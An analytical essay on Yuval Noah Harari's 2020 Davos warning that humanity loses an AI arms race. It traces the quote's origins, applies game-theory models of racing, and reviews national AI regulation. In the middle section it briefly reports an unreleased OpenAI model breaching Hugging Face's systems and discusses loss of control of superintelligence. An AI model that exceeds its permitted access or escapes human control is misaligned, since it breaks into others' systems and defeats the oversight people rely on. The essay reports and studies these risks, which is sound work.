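# Yuval Noah Harari's 2020 Davos warning about an AI arms race

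## What Harari said at Davos, and where the phrase "worst outcome" comes from

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who trained in medieval and military history. He became famous with *Sapiens*, a history of the human species, and followed it with two books about the present and future, *Homo Deus* and *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*.

In January 2020 Harari spoke at least twice at the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum, a gathering of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. First he joined a public discussion with Ren Zhengfei, founder of the Chinese technology company Huawei (the Ren session). Then he gave a keynote speech, "How to Survive the 21st Century" (the keynote). Both times he warned of an arms race in artificial intelligence (AI) and bioengineering. In the keynote he said that humanity would lose such a race whoever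 won it, that no nation can regulate these technologies by itself, and that nationalism and globalism do not contradict each other.

### The keynote

The World Economic Forum's video *How to survive the 21st century with Yuval Noah Harari* (2020) lasts just under 24 minutes. Bain & Company's *Davos 2020* (2020) reports that the firm's chairman, Orit Gadiesh, led a discussion between Harari and Mark Rutte, then prime minister of the Netherlands.

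The Forum also published the text of the speech as *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (Harari, 2020). Harari began with three "existential challenges": nuclear war, ecological collapse and technological disruption. He treated the first two as familiar and spent most of his time on the third.

Harari first argued that automation will eliminate millions of jobs. New ones will appear, he said, but a fifty-year-old truck driver may not manage to become a software engineer, let alone retrain every few years as AI improves. Those who fail would form a "useless class", by which he meant useless to the economic and political system, not to their friends and families.

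Harari thought AI could open a similar gap between countries. In the nineteenth century, a few countries, including Britain and Japan, industrialised first and went on to conquer and exploit most of the world. He then mentioned an arms race for the first time, saying that it was already under way, with China and the United States in the lead, and that the countries left behind might go bankrupt or become data colonies. By a data colony he meant a country that outsiders control because they hold the personal data of its people and leaders. He asked the audience to imagine somebody in San Francisco or Beijing who knows the entire medical and personal history of every politician, judge and journalist in a country, and so would not need to send soldiers to control it. He said "far more primitive AI" than robots that rebel against humans would be enough for this.

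Harari next warned of digital dictatorships, his term for regimes that use AI and biometric data (bodily measurements such as heart rate) to monitor everyone all the time. He expressed the danger as a formula, B x C x D = AHH, meaning that biological knowledge multiplied by computing power and data equals the ability to hack humans. Hacking a person means knowing their fears and weaknesses better than they do, well enough to predict and manipulate their decisions. Nobody could calculate anything with this formula, but the multiplication implies that if any one factor is close to zero, so is the ability to hack humans. This fits his remark that neither the Gestapo nor the KGB could hack millions of people. He described a future North Korea in which everyone wears a biometric bracelet, and a citizen who claps for the leader while feeling angry ends up in the gulag. He told the Davos audience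 that the elite would not escape either, since Stalin's state watched senior communists more closely than anyone else.

Harari also described dangers that could arise without a dictator. People might leave so many decisions to algorithms that no human understands the financial system any more. Governments, companies and armies might engineer humans for intelligence and discipline while neglecting compassion. He called these possibilities rather than prophecies, because people can use the same technology to build very different societies.

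He turned to politics only about two thirds of the way through. He said that all three challenges need global cooperation and that no nation can regulate AI and bioengineering alone. Almost every country, he predicted, will say that it does not want killer robots or genetically engineered babies but must act first because it cannot trust its rivals. If we allow such a race to develop, he said, "it doesn't really matter who wins the arms race – the loser will be humanity".

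Harari next discussed nationalism and globalism, using the football World Cup as an example of rivals who agree on rules, and then turned to peace. He said that for thousands of years, any two neighbouring countries might plausibly have gone to war within a year. Humanity had escaped this "jungle", but he compared the global order that made the escape possible to a house that everyone now lives in and nobody repairs. He closed by appealing to the leaders in the hall, saying that rats might one day rebuild civilisation if humans wiped themselves out, but that he hoped to rely on the leaders instead.

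The passage on the arms race is 69 words long, about three per cent of the speech. It is important despite its length because it is the only place where Harari explains why countries would build things they do not want. It does not fit well with the earlier part on inequality, where he describes the race as already under way, because here he treats it as something we might still "allow".

In Huawei's transcript of the session, *Ren Zhengfei and Yuval Noah Harari at Davos* (2020), an audience member doubted that there was a race at all, since China seemed to use AI only for civilian purposes. Harari replied that by an arms race he did not necessarily mean weapons, and that no clear border separates commercial from political imperialism. An arms race in his sense is therefore a rivalry between states and companies to lead in AI or bioengineering, whether or not weapons are involved. By this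 definition, the race for the lead was plainly under way by 2020. The most natural reading is that the world could still prevent the race from spreading to things that every side would rather not build. But Harari never made that distinction himself, and in the same session he called autonomous weapons "a real arms race" in the present tense.

### The date, and what the press picked out

Harari gave the keynote on Thursday 23 January 2020, the date in the photo caption above the World Economic Forum's text. The Forum's round-up of the third day, *Dispatches from the frontline of the 'war on nature'* (2020), includes the speech. Quartz's *Climate strike, going home, and news from elsewhere* (2020), a newsletter for delegates on the Friday, named Harari the winner of "day three". Only The Sociable's *Hackable humans can become godlike or fall to digital dictators lording over data colonies*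 (2020) gives a different date, Wednesday the 22nd, which is almost certainly a mistake. A photograph in The Christian Science Monitor's *Finding your inner globalist* (2020) is from 21 January, the day of the Ren session, although the article is about the keynote.

Few reporters emphasized the line about humanity losing. The Forum headed its item "We're in an AI arms race" but quoted from the earlier passage on inequality and data colonies. Quartz and The Sociable both chose the remark that humans are now "hackable animals", and The Sociable also included the useless class. The Christian Science Monitor led with the World Cup.

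An exception was RBC's *Day Four at Davos* (2020), a Royal Bank of Canada report that quoted the line in slightly altered form and then objected to the speech. The bank argued that Harari assumed a few technology firms would dominate the whole world, even though Europe was writing its own data rules and America was likely to make business difficult for Chinese firms. This is a fair objection to some of what he said about data colonies and the power of platforms, but it does little to weaken the arms race claim, since one would expect a race in a world that splits into rival blocs.

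Coverage of the Ren session also varied. The World Economic Forum's *'The US should be proud of Huawei'* included Harari's phrase "imperial arms race" and his account of hacking humans. Axios' *Huawei CEO at Davos* (2020) reported the comparison with the atom bomb, autonomous weapons, and his hopeful closing suggestion that engineers could build tools to watch governments and big corporations on behalf of citizens.

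### "Almost guarantees the worst outcome"

The claim that an AI arms race "guarantees the worst outcome" is not in the keynote, and the word "guarantee" does not appear in the published text. The closest thing to it in Davos came two days earlier, at the Ren session, officially titled "A Future Shaped by a Technology Arms Race", as Deccan Herald reported. The Huawei transcript shows that the chair, Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, read Harari something he had written for the magazine, which said that an arms race in AI or biotechnology "almost guarantees the worst outcome" and that "the loser will be humanity itself". He agreed ("Yes, because") and described how mistrust drives each side to do what it knows to be dangerous.

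The phrase comes from Harari's *We need a post-liberal order now* (2018), which used the same words about the worst outcome, including "almost". The next sentence said that whoever wins, "the loser will likely be humanity itself". Minton Beddoes left out "likely" when she read it at Davos, and Harari did not correct her. The same day, The Sociable's *Tech arms race 'will give corporations, governments the ability to hack human beings'* (2020) opened by attributing the words she had read, "the loser will be humanity itself", to Harari as something he said at the Forum.

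A few days later, in an interview for Axios' *How AI, surveillance and biometrics could converge in a tech arms race*, Harari used the phrase again, this time in his own voice and specifically about privacy. He imagined that some countries let employers use an AI that analyses a job applicant's entire life, while others resist it as stressful and discriminatory. If the first group gains an economic advantage, companies in the second will press their governments to allow it too. He called this a race to the bottom and said that an arms race in fields like AI "almost guarantees the worst outcomes in terms of privacy".

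The argument was several years old by then. The subtitle of Harari's essay *The age of disorder* (2017) already described disruptive technology as a threat that no nation can fight on its own. Worrall's (2018) interview with him for National Geographic, *Will Smart Robots Fight Our Wars and Take Our Jobs?*, contained nearly the whole political part of the keynote sixteen months before Davos: the same three global problems, how countries that see themselves as good build killer robots because others are unscrupulous, and the conclusion that regulation needs a global agreement. Harari said the AI race had begun in the preceding two or three years. A month later he told Kaufman (2018), in *Watch Out Workers, Algorithms Are Coming to Replace You — Maybe* for The New York Times, that a race "will almost certainly guarantee the worst possible outcome".

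Harari had used the line about winners and losers by May 2019, when he told Euronews: "Whoever wins this race it doesn't matter, humanity will be the loser." Churm's *A.I. is as threatening as climate change and nuclear war* paraphrased this as a warning that a race would result in the destruction of humanity, which goes further than Harari's quoted words. The sentence about China and the United States leading the race also appears almost word for word in YES's *Yuval Harari*, a speaker's page from a 2019 conference. The keynote was a polished version of a talk he had been giving for some time, and nothing in its arms race passage responded to a particular event of January 2020.

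These small differences in wording affect how the claim can be tested. Without "almost", it is a universal law, and a single arms race that ended tolerably would refute it. Harari himself cited such a case to Axios, saying that the Cold War threatened nuclear Armageddon but ended peacefully, and that "nothing is really inevitable". Adding "almost" makes the claim about probability, so one good ending can't settle it. A paraphrase can also lose the "if" in the keynote, which allows that the race might never develop, whereas "almost" allows that a race might still turn out well.

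Dropping "in terms of privacy" changes what the warning is about. The hiring example gives a reason to expect that countries will give up their protections against surveillance as they compete, but no reason to expect war or human extinction. Combining the "guarantee" from one occasion, the breadth from another and the Davos setting from a third produces a stronger statement than any Harari is on record as making.

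Harari was not always careful with his wording either. He included "likely" when he made this claim in print but left it out when he spoke, saying "the loser will be humanity" in both the keynote and the Euronews interview.

He was also vague about what the worst outcome is. He comes closest to explaining it in the 2018 essay, where he follows the sentence about humanity losing with the statement that "in an arms race, all regulations will collapse", and gives experiments on human babies and autonomous weapons as examples. That describes a world without limits on dangerous technology, which is not the same as human extinction. In the last minute of the keynote, Harari does say that humanity "will probably annihilate itself" if the global order collapses and we return to the jungle of constant war, but he does not mention the arms race there.

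## Why an arms race might leave no winner

Harari gave his fullest account in the Ren session of why an arms race, with or without weapons, goes wrong. In Huawei's transcript, he imagines each side thinking that "we're the good guys" but that it cannot trust its rivals and cannot stay behind. Combined with the keynote, this gives an argument in five steps:

1. Each state would rather nobody took some dangerous step, such as building autonomous weapons.
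2. No state can trust its rivals to hold back.
3. Each state thinks that coming second is worse than racing.
4. So they all race, and any hope of regulation is lost.
5. Everyone ends up worse off than if all had held back.

Because of its first step, the argument applies only to technologies that every side would prefer to do without. Killer robots may fit that description, but much of what states and companies compete over does not, since governments want AI that finds drugs or raises productivity. Harari told the Ren session that the logic of autonomous weapons was "likely to spread to more and more areas", but he did not say why.

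### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The five steps look like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), uses the payoffs below to show how supporters of racing see the competition for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and only the ranking of the numbers matters.

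| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

For either player, however, holding back alone is worse than joint racing and has the lowest payoff, 0. "The worst outcome" must therefore mean the worst for humanity as a whole, including the billions of people in countries that are not competing. The table leaves those people out, so Harari needs a further premise about the harm a race does to them.

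The prisoner's dilemma also fits badly with his emphasis on trust. In the table, A should race even if it is certain that B will hold back. Trust only matters if racing alone is less attractive, for instance because the racer endangers itself. Lowering that one payoff from 4 to 2 produces a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone:

| | B holds back | B races |
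|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. Taking the numbers at face value, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Mistrust can still start a race, but the two sides can end it if they come to trust each other. This case is closer to what Harari describes, and whether it matches reality depends on how much a state would gain by racing alone.

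### An experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play a race online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338.

Each participant played a company competing against one other company. In every round, each chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more points. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by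 a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

This maximum risk is written here as r. (In the paper it is p with the subscript r and the superscript "max", and plain p is the chance that the race ends.) Two players who always choose safe development each earn one point a round and split the prize, so each expects 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points. Two players who always choose unsafe development each earn two points a round, which makes 50 + 9 × 2 = 68, but they keep this only with probability 1 − r. Their expected payoff is therefore 68(1 − r), so both do better in an all-out race than in a safe one unless r is above about 0.13.

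The authors also work out what happens if one player always races and the other never does. The racer expects 121.6(1 − r) points and the other 5.4. For players limited to these two strategies, the game therefore changes with the risk:

| Maximum risk r | Type of game |
|---|---|
| Below 0.13 | Racing is best for each player, and for both together |
| 0.13 to 0.515 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.515 to 0.921 | Stag hunt |
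| Above 0.921 | Safe development is best whatever the other player does |

By this calculation, none of the three groups was in a prisoner's dilemma. The game was harder than the table suggests, because players could switch between safe and unsafe development. A player who chose unsafe development once and then played safe could beat an always-safe opponent by half a step at almost no risk.

The results supported neither of the two preregistered hypotheses. People chose unsafe development about 56% of the time after the first round, whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In a third group, added later with a maximum risk of 10%, the figure was 64%.

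The main finding, from an exploratory analysis, was that people were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. In one regression, the odds were about 2.4 times as high. This fits Harari's account of mistrust, although the authors warn that they cannot show that one move caused the next. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker, because the effect of falling behind was barely significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in the other.

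In the experiment, the risk falls only on the racer, whereas in the race Harari describes, the losers suffer too. A player who deliberately stays behind in the experiment faces no risk, and the model favours doing so when the maximum risk is 90%.

### Would a selfish state hold back?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is against everyone's interest, even the likely winner's. They lower the payoff for joint racing from 2 to 1, because haste increases several dangers, including preventive war, misuse of AGI and loss of control over it. They add that a test revealing a dangerous system is of little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the leader may not be able to dominate anyone. Rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres, and a small lead may not be enough.

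Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but with these numbers it is still the better choice unless a state is certain that its rival will hold back. If the rival holds back, the state gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Their argument therefore depends on their further claims that cooperation brings extra benefits and that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race regardless.

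*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case by allowing catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. (Dung is one of the seven authors, and two others work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at virtually all intellectual tasks.) In the paper's model, a state gets 1 for winning safely, 0 for losing safely if the winner takes everything, and −C if anyone loses control of superintelligence. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while a state that pauses has none.

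For two equally matched states, at the lower of the paper's two example levels of technological uncertainty, the model predicts that both will race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each state pauses even if the other races. So a government that thought losing control was ten times as bad as winning was good (C = 10) would stop on its own. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, so the results depend heavily on a quantity that nobody can measure. The model also favors pausing, because it assumes that a state that pauses can still win, and with a perfectly safe system, which makes a pause more like a careful race than a moratorium.

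The finance researcher Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, also assumes that everyone shares the catastrophe but reaches the opposite conclusion. Suppose that AGI is worth V, costs I to deploy and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, everyone suffers a loss of D. When the winner takes everything, the two sides expect:

- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

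The term containing D is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels out when the state compares the two. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however severe the catastrophe. For example, if π is 0.5, I is 1 and D is 10, a state will deploy AGI once V exceeds 2, although its expected payoff is negative until V reaches 12. Tan calls the range from 2 to 12 the "suicide region". If D rises to 100, the region extends from 2 to 102.

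The two models differ on what happens when a state waits. In Roussel and colleagues' model, waiting makes catastrophe less likely. In Tan's, the rival deploys its own AGI instead, with the same chance of disaster, and there is no option in which nobody deploys. Tan says the model describes a race already under way, and that restraint may be stable before one begins. He finds that even during a race, a state can reasonably wait if reliable monitoring shows that its rival is far behind, and that sharing the prize equally removes the incentive to go first.

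Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Chinese companies may be more committed. Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. If the Chinese state is still undecided, governments can avoid the situation Tan's model describes.

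### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Supporters of racing deny Harari's claim that it doesn't matter who wins, and they have serious arguments. If AGI lets one country dominate the others, people have good reason to care whether that country is a democracy. If AGI is safe, it could cure diseases and make everyone richer, and delay would postpone those benefits. Safety researchers may also need powerful systems to study, in which case slowing AI down would slow their work.

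Ren Zhengfei gave a more optimistic answer in the Ren session. He said that people had always been able to put new technology to good use, and that atomic science had produced electricity and radiation therapy as well as bombs. He thought AI could not do as much harm as the bomb, but he was talking about "weak AI", which works within a closed system with clear rules. His view was reasonable for the industrial uses he had in mind, such as mining, but it does not apply to the systems of 2026. That August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that an unreleased model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

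The nuclear arms race is a better argument for optimism, because it did not end in nuclear war. Harari accepted this at Davos, saying that the Cold War showed how rivals can agree on rules once they recognise a common threat. But he thought AI was different, because everyone knows that nobody can win an all-out nuclear war, whereas many people think, "with some good reason", that they can win an AI arms race. So he thought the temptation to try was much greater. Similarly, in Tan's model, a state that waits in a nuclear standoff survives, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason not to strike first.

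Harari's comparison is uneven, though, since he compares fighting a nuclear war with building AI. The closer parallel is the race to build the bomb, which the United States won in 1945. It then had a monopoly for four years and did not take over the world. The comparison supports Harari only if building AI is dangerous in a way that building bombs was not.

In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), an edited conversation from a London event that October, Harari says that humans decide what to do with nuclear energy, but that AI can make decisions by itself. If he is right, deterrence is less reassuring, because it works by discouraging people from using a weapon that already exists. Rendall and colleagues think that deterrence is almost certain to fail in the long run, and that the nuclear record may therefore be misleading.

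### How OpenAI plans for a careless rival

OpenAI has a written policy for the situation Harari describes. Its main safety document, the *Preparedness Framework*, bars the company from releasing a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But in an April 2025 update, OpenAI said "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew criticism.

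OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". These conditions make the clause much narrower than a promise to match whatever a rival does, but OpenAI's precautions still depend partly on those of its rivals, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

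On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, after the Hugging Face breach, it said it was rewriting the document. It is unclear whether the new version keeps the clause.

The company also paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Tan predicts that "warning shots", accidents short of a global catastrophe, will not deter the race to AGI. The pause shows that a leading competitor can stop part of its work after an accident, though a temporary pause by one company hardly refutes his prediction.

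### From data colonies to superintelligence

In 2020 Harari mostly feared what people would do to each other with AI, through data colonies and digital dictatorships. By 2026 he feared losing control to AI itself. "Fascism isn't the worst-case scenario," he said at the London event. "Fascism is still human." He supported using existing systems in medicine and transport and did not want to stop AI altogether, but his advice was "don't race to superintelligence".

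He explained part of this change at a talk in Tokyo in March 2025 (Keio University X Dignity Center, *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari*, 2025). Ten years earlier, he had thought AI might surpass humans in hundreds of years. By 2025, developers in the United States and China were telling him they could have AGI within five years, or even one.

This change strengthens his claim that humanity loses whoever wins. A country that controls a data colony has won something, at least in the short run, but if superintelligence escapes human control, the country that built it loses along with everyone else. The stronger claim needs stronger evidence. In London, Harari argued that no less intelligent entity has ever controlled a more intelligent one, and gave the example that chickens do not control humans. However, people design AI systems and choose how to train them, whereas chickens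 did neither for humans. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger very seriously, still call it uncertain whether a superintelligence's goals would conflict with ours.

At Keio, Harari also described what he calls the paradox of trust. He asks AI developers why they are rushing, and some reply that they would like to slow down but cannot trust their competitors. He then asks whether they can trust the superintelligent AI they are building, and they say yes. He finds this strange, because humans have thousands of years of experience learning to trust each other and none with superintelligence. He concluded that people need to rebuild trust among themselves first.

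His evidence is a set of private conversations. The developers' position is not strictly contradictory, because a company can test and modify its own AI but cannot do this to a rival. But Tan's model shows how developers' confidence in their own AI could make a race worse. If a developer thinks its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, D no longer cancels out, and the value of going first rises by D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. With probabilities of 90% and 80%, this adds 10 if D, the damage from a catastrophe, is 100, and adds 100 if D is 1,000. The developers who most fear a disaster then have the strongest reason to hurry. If two rivals each believe their own system is safer, at least one of them is wrong.

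## Whether one nation can regulate AI or bioengineering alone

"No nation can regulate AI and bioengineering by itself," Harari said in the keynote, straight after saying that no nation can prevent nuclear war or stop ecological collapse by itself. The comparison is loose. A country can't prevent nuclear war alone because another country can start one, but any parliament can pass a law on AI, and several have. His sentence could mean at least four things:

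1. National rules have no effect, even at home.
2. National rules cannot stop harm that starts abroad.
3. National rules erode, because rivals do without them.
4. No single country can set rules that others follow.

Harari did not say which he meant. His earlier interviews suggest he mostly meant erosion. He probably never believed that national rules do nothing at home, although that is the most literal reading of his words.

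### Rules at home

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest AI law so far. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the law firm Cooley, but its duties arrive in stages:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots |
| August 2026 | Powers to inspect and fine those providers; duties to label AI-generated content |
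| December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside other products |

High-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to the last two dates. One reason, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies the technical standards before they had to comply. The amendment also added the ban on sexual images to the list of prohibited practices in the European Commission's *AI Act*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to mistake the amendment for a broad pause.

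The European Commission can now restrict an AI model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed as a result, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

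The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff for this work when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). National governments will police most high-risk systems, but only eight of the 27 had told the Commission who their point of contact was by March 2026, seven months after the deadline (Gao (高), 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

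China also has binding rules. Its Interim Measures of July 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public to file their algorithms with the government, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values" (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Such rules change products. For example, the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. A determined state can evidently control AI within its borders, but these rules are strictest about speech and do not stop the state itself from building a digital dictatorship.

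Some US states have moved ahead of Congress in regulating AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

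The bank RBC objected at the time that Europe was going its own way on data. It was thinking of the power of technology firms, but the objection also applies here, because Europe's data law shows that a government can impose rules on companies based elsewhere. Still, the EU is a weaker counterexample to the words "no nation" than California or China, because it is 27 nations acting together, which is what Harari recommends.

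### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread abroad without a treaty. A company that wants to sell in Europe has to follow European rules, and it will follow them everywhere if making one product for the whole world is cheaper than making two. Other governments may then copy the rules, partly because their own exporters already comply. The effect depends on a market too large to give up and a product that is hard to split into regional versions.

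The AI Act meets the condition about the market. As Gao notes, it covers foreign providers that sell AI systems in Europe and those whose systems produce output that organisations in the EU use. It is less clear whether AI is hard to split. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively predicted that parts of the Act would spread, above all through the high-risk systems of large American companies. That same year, Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution expected a more limited effect. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, so the most specific prediction remains untested.

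The evidence on general-purpose models is mixed. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it in Europe has also tested it for users elsewhere, so this kind of rule should spread easily. Rules about data and features are easier to confine to one region. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a model that could process images from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment.

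More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Gao, and OpenAI has extended its watermarks to audio. One would expect this if the Brussels effect were working. But a company may have its own reasons to label its output, and signing a European code doesn't show whether it does the same in Brazil.

Governments have copied the European law less than companies have. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles it in placing extra duties on "high-impact" systems, but the US government has rejected the European approach altogether.

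American control of AI chips is a clearer case of one country setting rules for others. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own export rules the next year. Washington had leverage because the supply chain depends on American technology. This disproves the claim that no single country can set rules others follow, but the rules cover who gets the chips, not how safely anyone uses them.

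### Race talk as an argument against rules

Harari himself argued in his 2018 interview with Worrall that a country can ban human genetic engineering but will soon want to lift the ban if China is creating super-humans. On this view, a national ban can work until competition from countries without one makes it seem too disadvantageous to keep.

Abiri finds politicians and companies making this argument about AI and calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the US government that state laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. The tactic predates chatbots. When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified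 to the Senate in 2018, his notes included a warning that breaking up the company would strengthen Chinese firms.

Companies also use the race to argue for some kinds of oversight. In the same consultation, Anthropic wanted the government to remove barriers to deployment and to be able to test any powerful AI system quickly.

For China, Abiri cites the final version of the 2023 measures, which dropped a blanket licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand that output be accurate. President Xi Jinping has urged the country to occupy the "high ground" in AI. But Abiri acknowledges that the evidence for Beijing's motives is more circumstantial because its deliberations are opaque. Beijing might have dropped the accuracy rule simply because no chatbot could meet it.

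The argument that a country will fall behind its rivals if it regulates AI alone has had mixed success in the United States. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the previous administration's order on AI, calling its requirements a threat to American technological leadership. In May, the House of Representatives voted to block state AI laws for ten years, and supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1, and the laws in New York and Illinois followed.

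Europe's delay comes closer to what Harari predicted. The EU has put off duties for some AI systems by sixteen months, including those that analyse job applicants, which was Harari's own example. In July 2025, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The official explanation, that standards were missing, is also plausible. The EU has also only postponed the rules, and it kept to its timetable for general-purpose models, where international competition is fiercest.

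Abiri thinks the Regulation Sacrifice fails even as a strategy, because technological leads don't last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, which is too brief a lead to justify permanently giving up safeguards. If he is right, governments that scrap rules to stay ahead are making a mistake, but Harari's prediction only requires them to be tempted. AI's rapid spread also limits what a national law can achieve, since a capability that one country restrains may soon be available from another.

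Trump stated the US government's position on 19 November 2026, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He said that AI was "almost completely good" but had bad elements that needed careful management. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House press pool reports, he added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation instead. The first wording rejects strong rules of any kind, including American ones, while the second rejects only international rules. He announced no new policy in the remarks that IANS quoted.

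### Gene-edited babies

Two months after Harari's remark about super-humans, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create the first gene-edited babies, twin girls known as Lulu and Nana. He had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos to alter CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV need to infect cells. The father was HIV-positive, but doctors already had safe ways to keep him from passing on the virus, so the girls bore the risks of the experiment for little medical benefit. A third gene-edited child was born later.

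Scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment, and He's university dismissed him, whereas Harari's argument implies that China would protect its lead and other countries would relax their rules. On 30 December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. Less than four weeks later, Harari warned in his keynote that countries would engineer babies because they could not trust their rivals, but he did not mention that China had just jailed a scientist for doing so.

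China's guidelines had forbidden such pregnancies since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty. In 2021, China amended its criminal code to make implanting edited embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

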